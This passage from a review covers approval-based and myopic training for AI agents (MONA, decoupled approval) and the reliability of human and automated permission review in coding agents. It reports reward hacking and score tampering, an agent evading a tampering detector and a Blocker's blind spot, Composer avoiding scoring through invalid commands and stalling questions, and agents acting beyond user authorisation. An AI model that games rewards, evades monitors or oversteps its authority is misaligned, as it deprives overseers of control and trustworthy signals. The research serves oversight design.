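Myopic optimisation had removed the path from the rewrite to later rewards, but the new score restored it. Within a single step, the rewrite now affected the frozen model's decision, which in turn affected the approval. A discount factor of 0 in the code therefore does not show that an agent lacks an incentive to set up later hacks, so the designer also has to check what information went into each score.

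Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the supervisor does | Weak point |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally, and approves of actions that would help | Rules out plans that the supervisor could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does | The agent can still make a single bad action look good |
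| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the supervisor into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator, and judges the result | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
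| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and calculates approval from the rewards | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used scores of this kind. The frozen model resembles the fourth method. They did not test the whole range of methods, so the order rests mostly on reasoning.

Human-in-the-loop approval cannot easily move down this list, since the supervisor scores each action before it has any outcome. Decoupled approval has similar protection unless the designer simulates the action in the query, because the agent does not carry that action out. The danger is greatest when an agent works alone and a supervisor scores its steps afterwards. Suppose the first ten steps of a task manipulate the supervisor into admiring the result. If the supervisor reads to the end before scoring, all ten steps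 earn high approval, much as they would under ordinary training. Hiding the ending from the supervisor prevents this but makes the scores less accurate.

### Choosing the step size and the horizon

MONA limits what an agent can gain across steps, so the designer must decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. A chat reply and a single web request are each one step. If an agent can submit a script of ten commands, the whole script is one step, and the training method does not restrict how the commands work together.

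Small steps are easier to oversee because they allow fewer strategies. If each step has five options, a supervisor judging one step compares five possibilities, while ten steps allow nearly ten million (5¹⁰) sequences. Lindner adds that a long sequence can lead the agent into situations people do not understand, where they may trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement.

Very small steps, such as a robot's individual motor commands, are hard to approve. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the supervisor can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage. These requirements may conflict for a highly capable agent, since even the smallest meaningful command might do serious harm.

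The horizon offers a second control. Instead of one step, the designer can let the agent optimise over M steps and use the supervisor's forecast for everything after that:

rᴵ₁ + γrᴵ₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rᴵ_M + rᴬ_M

Training the agent to look M steps ahead is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when M equals the length of the task. A fixed cut-off protects against distant gains more strongly than a discount factor does, because corruption beyond the cut-off doesn't directly count, however large it is.

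When M is greater than 1, rewards just beyond the horizon can still influence the agent indirectly. They affect what it will do at its next step, which changes what it can expect to earn within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to predict but probably milder than ordinary optimisation.

A longer horizon is safe only if every hack takes more steps than the horizon covers. When the researchers changed Camera Dropbox so that blocking the camera required two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead without hacking. Outside such experiments, designers do not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to make a cautious guess at a safe horizon.

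Hacks that fit within one step need other remedies. In the coding task, both kinds of agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code discouraged this. Lindner considers such hacks easier to notice and fix than multi-step ones, and expects multi-step hacks to be more severe in future systems trained over long horizons.

### Good strategies the supervisor cannot foresee

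In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor who scored moves by their apparent usefulness would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Losing the move would have brought no benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy might be a discovery or an exploit. The supervisor may be unable to tell which, and MONA gives up both kinds of strategy.

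A MONA agent can still exceed human performance, because people recognise good plans more easily than they produce them. But it will usually earn less observed reward than an ordinary agent, which means worse results when the reward is accurate.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all. If the monitor's verdict is also part of the reward, an ordinary agent may learn to hide the unwanted behaviour rather than stop it. A MONA agent gains nothing later from evading the monitor, so it has less reason to prepare to evade it.

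### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the paper on decoupled approval, questioned the approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Ngo's first objection is that a supervisor who rewards outcomes only has to recognise a good one, while a supervisor who approves actions must know in advance how each action leads to a good outcome. AlphaGo's programmers could reward wins without understanding the moves. Rohin Shah agreed that this is a serious handicap when people can specify the reward correctly.

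The second objection is that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. For any approval function M, there is a reward that makes a far-sighted agent prefer the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 4, and γ = 0.9. The equivalent reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, to this reward and gets 5, the same value a short-sighted agent gets from approval alone. The two agents therefore rank actions identically, so if planning years ahead helps one of them choose well, it also helps the other.

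Shah accepted this point but thought it missed the main benefit. A small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous strategy the best one, while a small mistake in approval rarely does. In Coast Runners, for example, the reward function favoured going round in circles, but a person scoring each action would not have approved of that.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot influence its scores, as Ngo acknowledged. If it can, a far-sighted agent has an incentive to corrupt later scores that a myopic agent lacks. Ngo thought this would rarely matter, because an agent was unlikely to discover tampering by chance, and one that tampered on purpose would already have dangerous aims. The coding experiment weakens the first part of that argument, because the agent discovered tampering through ordinary trial and error when the task gave it control over part of its own evaluation.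 The second part still stands, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning does not reward if it became disposed to do so in some other way.

Ngo's third objection, which Filan raised with Lindner, is the most troublesome for approval. Suppose an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor scores the first paragraph by imagining the rest. The imagined book might contain pro-AI propaganda that persuades the supervisor or that they expect to sell well. If they therefore approve the first paragraph, training reinforces a plan to manipulate readers, even though only that paragraph's score counted.

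The safest method in the ranking avoids much of this problem. A supervisor who imagines finishing the book themselves will imagine propaganda only if they would have written it. Ngo argued against such restrictions in general, saying that a forecast too vague to reproduce the manipulation is also too vague to guide difficult work, such as choosing a bolt for a rocket months before launch. Shah hoped that supervisors with AI assistance could be more capable than the agents they train, and could judge actions in ways other than predicting outcomes. Neither side had experiments on this question. The manipulation problem is most serious when the supervisor tries to predict exactly what the agent will do next, which is another reason to prefer approval based on plans the supervisor understands.

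### Replacing perfect forecasts with a learned model

The Camera Dropbox results depend on forecasts that no real supervisor could give. Before turning to learned approval, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* used data released by the MONA team to confirm the original difference between ordinary training and MONA. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect forecasts produced no hacking and almost always led to intended behaviour. This checked the published numbers but did not independently repeat the training.

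The learned approval score was the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. None of the agents trained this way returned to frequent hacking, but they performed poorly. The best of them, with its 11.9% rate of intended behaviour, had an average true return of −0.363, not far above the −0.5 in step penalties that an agent gets for achieving nothing in 50 steps.

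Very short training may explain much of this. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length attempts at the task, compared with roughly a million steps in the original work. Most configurations were run only once. An agent that can barely push a block has little opportunity to obstruct a camera with one, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the approval was safe. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

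The classifiers also learned from examples that already distinguished hacks from intended behaviour. MONA is attractive mainly because the supervisor does not need to recognise the hack, but this experiment did not test whether a learned model could give useful approval without recognising it.

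## Working out the delay and the human hours

Asking people about an agent's actions takes up their time, and the agent loses time if it waits for their answers. Suppose an assistant takes 500 actions in a day, each lasting 2 seconds, and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Under human-in-the-loop approval, the work takes 500 × 22 seconds, or about 3 hours. Under decoupled approval, the assistant finishes in 17 minutes, but the supervisor still spends 2.8 hours judging the 500 actions, the same as under human-in-the-loop approval.

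The wait also depends on when the supervisor is available. If they look at proposals only once an hour, human-in-the-loop approval lets through one action an hour. The same work then takes three weeks, although the supervisor still spends only 2.8 hours judging.

### Human blocking in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues measured the human time needed to check every action in three Atari games. In each game, they counted one outcome as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

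The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. They set it to block some safe actions rather than risk missing a catastrophe. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

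The Road Runner agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it could then replay part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for its enemy in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

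The study dealt with catastrophes rather than tampering. The agent could not corrupt the person's verdicts, and the person only had to see that a disaster was imminent, which took no skill at the game. Scoring how good an action is, including its later consequences, would probably take longer.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as follows:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

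For Pong, this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The Blocker needed only 120 examples because the catastrophe was simple, and the examples came quickly because the untrained agent kept heading for the bottom of the screen. Once the agent had learned to stay away, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from the trained agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching.

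A well-behaved agent therefore produces few examples of catastrophes per hour of human oversight. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively and run into many catastrophes early, or training an agent in simulation to seek them out.

### A hundred million judgements

Uesato and colleagues trained their decoupled approval agents for about 100 million steps, which took 8 hours with 80 copies of the agent running at once. A neural network stood in for the human supervisor. If a person had judged every query at the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds, it would have taken 80 million seconds. That is about 926 days without a break, or 22,222 hours, which is about 12 years of full-time work. Even at 0.1 seconds per query, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed, it would have taken about 116 days without a break.

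This is what one experiment took, not a minimum for learning from approval. Uesato and colleagues wanted to see how agents behave at the end of training, and many runs stopped improving long before 8 hours. They also cite approval-based agents that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, or about 1,100 judgements at 0.8 seconds each.

The table shows how three common ways of saving time would affect the 100-million-step run. It gives the time until the last score arrives, assuming reviewers work in shifts around the clock.

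| Reviewers and queries | Human-in-the-loop approval | Decoupled approval | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer, every step | 926 days | 926 days | 22,222 |
| 80 reviewers, every step | 11.9 days | 11.6 days | 22,222 |
| 2,778 reviewers, every step | 11.9 days | 8 hours | 22,222 |
| 80 reviewers, 2.9% of steps | 16 hours | 8 hours | 640 |
| 80 reviewers, actions of 100 steps, 30 seconds each | 4.7 days | 4.3 days | 8,333 |

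Adding reviewers shortens the run but doesn't reduce the total hours they spend judging. Under human-in-the-loop approval, going beyond 80 reviewers doesn't shorten it further, because 80 copies of the agent can have only 80 proposals waiting at once. A designer could run more copies in a simulation, but an assistant that manages a company's only file system usually has to act one step at a time.

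Decoupled approval lets the agent act without waiting for each judgment, and reviewers can work on any number of queries at once. But if 80 reviewers had to judge every step, their speed would still limit how fast the agent learns. The agent could finish acting in 8 hours, before most of the scores had arrived, so it would have learned very little along the way.

*Sampling* reduces both the delay and the human hours. In 8 hours, 80 reviewers can judge 2.9% of the steps. Decoupled approval loses no immediate protection from sampling, because nobody reviews the actions the agent takes even when every step has a query. The agent gets fewer scores to learn from. Under human-in-the-loop approval, 97% of actions would run before anyone saw them. A reviewed action still couldn't corrupt its own score, but an unreviewed action could cause harm or corrupt later scores.

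*Larger actions* also reduce the delay and the human hours, but by less than they reduce the number of judgements. If each action covered 100 steps and took 30 seconds to judge, people would make 100 times fewer judgements but spend only 2.7 times fewer hours on them. A larger action also gives the agent more opportunity to tamper before anyone scores its next action.

Where tampering is common, using decoupled approval to avoid the wait could also add many hours of judging, because it needs more scores to average out the corruption.

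### Choosing which steps to ask about

Under decoupled approval, the tampering incentive can return if a designer with few reviewers sends them only the most worrying queries.

Take the two-action example again, with an agent that tampers half the time. Queries about tampering receive an average score of 5 and queries about the good action an average of 6. Suppose reviewers see every query about tampering but only one in ten about the good action. The expected update to the log-odds of tampering is then

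0.5 × 5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = +1.10

The correct update is −0.25. Corruption no longer cancels out, because most of the inflated scores that would have reinforced the good action never arrive. Multiplying the good action's scores by ten makes up for the missing queries and restores the update to −0.25. It is simpler to choose the steps at random, or based on the agent's state, before the agent draws either the action or the query.

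Human-in-the-loop approval allows more freedom, because the scores of 0 and 1 contain no corruption from the proposed action. The same selection would give an update of −0.025, which is too small but in the right direction. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could take a break while the agent is far from danger and return when it approaches an unfamiliar situation. They also describe a system that blocks only actions that may lead to unfamiliar situations and sends them to a person to judge later. For the file assistant, this might mean that deletions wait for approval and searches do not. The method for deciding when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is difficult.

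Agents can also learn to avoid being scored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as bad examples. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. An approval system that exempts harmless-looking actions from review could create a similar incentive.

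### What happens when scores arrive late

Uesato and colleagues count asynchronous judging as an advantage of decoupled approval. But their proof covers only updates to the policy that sampled the query, and the policy changes while reviewers work through a backlog.

Suppose the agent drew its queries while it was tampering half the time, but tampers only 10% of the time when the scores arrive. Queries about tampering still average 5, and those about the good action average 6. Using them without correction gives an expected update of

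0.5 × 5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 6 × 0.1 = +1.95

The correct update is −0.09, so the old scores would push the agent back towards tampering. The cancellation fails because more of the old queries are about tampering than would be under the current policy. Importance sampling again corrects this by multiplying each score by the query's current probability divided by its probability when the agent drew it. This ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for tampering and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the good action, which restores the update to −0.09.

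Late scores can also make training worse even when nothing corrupts them. The best evidence comes from experiments on language models, which developers often train *asynchronously*, with one set of machines generating responses while another updates the policy. The *staleness* of a response is the number of policy updates since the model wrote it. The rewards in these experiments come from automatic checks of mathematical answers, so the results show the effects of delay but not of tampering.

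*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this delay into the time spent generating a response and the time the response then waits in a queue. If a model starts a response with version 10 of its policy, finishes it when training has reached version 12, and learns from it at version 20, generation adds two updates of staleness and waiting adds eight. Slow human judging would increase the waiting time.

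Asynchronous training cut the time per update from 97 seconds to 26. But the best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 41.1% to 36.3%, and from 45.1% to 29.2% when the model could run code over several turns. Li and colleagues then discarded the stalest responses whenever the queue grew too long. This raised accuracy to 41.3% and 47.9%, respectively, at 28 seconds per update.

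A long queue does not make reviewers work faster, so it adds delay without adding scores. If a single reviewer spends 20 seconds on each query, a new query with 500 ahead of it waits 2.8 hours. Where people give the scores, the designer can discard old queries before anyone judges them, which also saves human hours. Under decoupled approval, the designer should choose which queries to discard by their age, not their content, for the same reason as in sampling.

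If the delay is unavoidable, the algorithm can take smaller steps. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a common policy gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They varied the step size and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates responses. Doubling the interval between refreshes roughly halved the largest step size at which training stayed stable.

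A short trial may not reveal the problem. With 32 updates between refreshes and a step size of 10⁻⁷, a model improved at first but collapsed after 320 updates. At a step size of 8 × 10⁻⁸, it remained stable for about 1,400 updates. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the step size doubled the time to collapse. Song and colleagues therefore warn that a longer period of improvement may only mean a later collapse, and advise testing the chosen settings for the full length of the intended training.

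Other corrections allow much longer delays. *GAC* (2026) reports that a corrected method reached 53.7% accuracy with a delay of 16 updates, compared with 53.8% without delay, while uncorrected training collapsed at a delay of 32. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated all the training responses in four large batches and used each for 1,024 updates. They traced the resulting instability to low-scoring responses that the policy had since become very unlikely to produce. With those responses excluded, the method matched or beat standard training on four of five models and took about two-thirds of the time.

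A similar schedule might suit human reviewers, who could judge one large batch of queries over several days before the next stage of training. But they would have to judge every query from a written record, and nobody has shown that these corrections preserve the protection against tampering.

Cursor instead tries to keep the delay short. Its users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, and the company can release a new version of Composer about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that nearly all the training data therefore comes from the current model, and that training on older data would increase the chance of over-optimising. The feedback also takes no reviewer hours, because it comes from users doing their own work. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, since users will judge a complete result. Judging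 the result would make the feedback less suitable as approval, which should not depend on how the action turned out.

### What an approval model saves and what it exposes

An approval model reduces both the delay and the human hours, because people score only a small share of the actions and the model scores the rest.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how large the saving can be. Their network predicted rewards and not approval, but the division of labour was the same. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took them 3–5 seconds on average. The network assigned rewards so that the clip with the higher total was more likely to win. If one clip's total was 1 higher, for instance, the basic formula gave it a 73% chance:

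P(A preferred to B) = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

The agent acted, people judged and the network learned at the same time, so none had to wait for the others. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and this took them between 30 minutes and 5 hours for each task. The researchers trained several networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this made the agent perform worse.

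More recent methods need fewer judgements still. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model on choices between pairs of responses. Their method updated the reward model after every 64 choices and used its uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well as a method that collected 200,000 choices before training began. Extrapolating, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million choices. A larger AI model simulated the human choices, so the gains might be different with human reviewers.

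If each choice took a person one minute, 20,000 choices would take 333 hours and 200,000 would take 3,333. The method that needs fewer choices saves human hours but can bring back some of the delay, because it needs new answers about 312 times during training. If reviewers took an hour to return each batch, the waiting would add up to 13 days, whereas the other method could collect all its answers at once.

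An approval model also gives the agent something new to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a model can be accurate on the responses people have judged and still fail during training, because the agent moves towards different responses and finds the ones the model overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical result, in which the learned score keeps rising while quality, as measured by a separate reference model, improves and then declines. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

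The Road Runner agent exploited its Blocker in the same way, and Uesato and colleagues saw an agent exploit a tampering detector similarly. They trained a network to detect when an agent interfered with the blocks that stored its score, and ended the episode when the network detected interference. The network caught an agent that had not trained against it in nearly every episode. But an agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

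Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new judgements throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The estimate of human hours should therefore count the time spent on these later judgements as well as the initial set. For the 100-million-step run, judging 1% of steps at 0.8 seconds each would take 222 hours.

An approval model's scores still need protection from the actions they evaluate. The model can score each proposed action before the agent takes it, which takes a fraction of a second, or it can score a query drawn separately from the action taken.

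The human judgements that train the model need protection too, even when they come from decoupled queries. A network that learns from all past scores together can come to prefer tampering, as Q-learning does when the policy changes, and needs the same correction. Alternatively, people can score the actions used for training before the agent carries them out, so that the agent waits for a person only on that small share of its actions.

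## How reliably people and automated reviewers judge proposed actions

Every approval arrangement assumes that the supervisor's scores are accurate. The best recent evidence on this comes from coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of them ask the user for permission before taking an action. The user's answer determines whether the action runs but isn't used to train the agent, so it provides evidence about the accuracy of review and not directly about tampering incentives. The user's task is also easier than the supervisor's, because the user only has to decide whether an action is acceptable, not how good it is.

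### What users do with permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many similar requests stop reading them. The 97% figure is not enough to show this, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve. Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and many users have written rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code without asking.

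Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference. Training an approval model on such answers would treat reflexive approvals as considered judgements.

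Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not reliably review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without close review, not significantly different from 67% of other developers. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so they do not show how many dangerous actions get approved.

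### The study of 1,053 testers

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

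| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

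Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a dangerous command. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and any reviewer can catch more of those by refusing more commands overall.

People did better in two other studies that used ordinary prompts for each action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe proposals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), reviewers stopped 59.6% of overreaching proposals. Reviewing was the participants' main task in both studies, and bad proposals were common, making up half of the proposals in the first and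 7 out of 18 in the second. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command per session. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, but the results suggest that people miss a larger share of bad proposals when these are rare, as they usually are in practice.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have involved different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The tester study does not contradict this advice, because its participants were responding to a stream of prompts rather than examining one important change.

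### What missed refusals would do to training

Suppose a training system scores approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and the supervisor always approves the good action but refuses tampering only as often as the testers refused dangerous commands. Tampering then scores 0.864 on average, so the gap between the two actions is 0.136, compared with 1 if the supervisor always refused tampering. Human approval would still favour the good action, but the agent would learn more slowly.

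Decoupled approval would lose more of its protection. If tampering adds 10 to the feedback only on queries about tampering, the agent learns to tamper once its probability of tampering exceeds the gap divided by 10. That threshold falls from 10% to about 1.4% as the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.14.

These calculations assume that the supervisor's lapses are random. A reviewer that approves the same bad action every time leaves no gap, and training would move the agent towards that action if it scored better than the alternatives. The Atari agent in Road Runner found such a blind spot in the network that was blocking actions that would kill it. If an automated reviewer were used in training, its 89% detection rate would therefore matter less than whether it consistently misses the same commands.

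### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design of the mode's automated reviewer. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, and the user can check them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to block them.

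The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds these because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming the user had implicitly agreed to it. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, which may contain text from untrusted sources. In Anthropic's tests, including both the explanations and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the least overreach, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

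The classifier works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same information and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Benign actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
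|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second estimate of misses is imprecise because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Adding the second stage lets more overreaching actions through, but it makes each block much more likely to be justified. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions overreach. The first stage alone would block about 93 of them, along with about 8,500 benign actions, so roughly one block in 92 would be justified. With both stages, the classifier would block 83 overreaching actions and about 400 benign ones, so about one block in six would be justified. If a person had to review every block, the first stage alone would recreate the stream of mostly harmless prompts that causes approval fatigue.

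When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer approach. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement on no review, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

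### Rules that the reviewer never received

Automated review did much worse when requests left the agent's authority unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests with a clear goal but an ambiguous target, scope or level of risk. The system let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason was that the classifier never received edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did receive, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the contrast with Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work tested.

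A later study of the same requests suggests that the reviewers mainly lacked information. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agents' tool output. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own.

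The researchers then added a statement of what the agent could change, such as files in a certain environment that belonged to a certain person. The reviewers judged the same actions with and without this statement:

| Reviewer | Authorised actions approved: original / with scope | Out-of-scope actions approved: original / with scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58% / 98% | 67% / 8% |
| Codex | 90% / 97% | 92% / 20–26% |
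| Qwen Code | 71% / 98% | 80% / 20% |

Under the original requests, all three reviewers approved out-of-scope actions slightly more often than authorised ones. Differences this small could be due to chance, but using these decisions as training scores would not have taught an agent to stay within its authority. When the scope was stated, the reviewers approved authorised actions at least 71 percentage points more often than out-of-scope ones.

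Stronger models did not solve the problem. With the original requests, the default model in Codex approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and a stronger one approved 82. In Claude Code, a stronger model had 1 miss out of 24 instead of 10, but only because it refused to complete the second stage of review, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, compared with 23 for the weaker model.

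Stating the rule was not always enough, because a reviewer also needs to know what an action affects. A command to cancel job 4172 does not show who owns the job. In a version of the test that used several models, reviewers who knew the rule but could not see the output of earlier commands missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could see it. Withholding tool output protects the reviewer from misleading text, but it can hide the facts needed to apply a rule. A designer could instead supply those facts, such as the owner of a job, from a record the agent cannot edit.

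A reviewer may also recognise that an action lacks authorisation and approve it anyway. Codex rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated low on authorisation and medium on risk, usually on the grounds that they were small, limited or reversible. Some errors vary between attempts. Claude Code missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three attempts.

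The statements of scope helped the agents as well as their reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 requests with the statements included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But the statements came from the test's answer key. Users would have to write their own, and the study did not test incomplete or mistaken ones.

These results partly support the argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) that human participation is indispensable because models cannot recover intentions that users never expressed. Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval while the agent was working. But a person can also participate by stating a rule once, before the agent starts.

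### Rules that users write in advance

Yan tested whether such rules protect users better than individual decisions. In a short scripted simulation of one day's tasks, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer had flagged. A third first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

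| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Decide on flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Write rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

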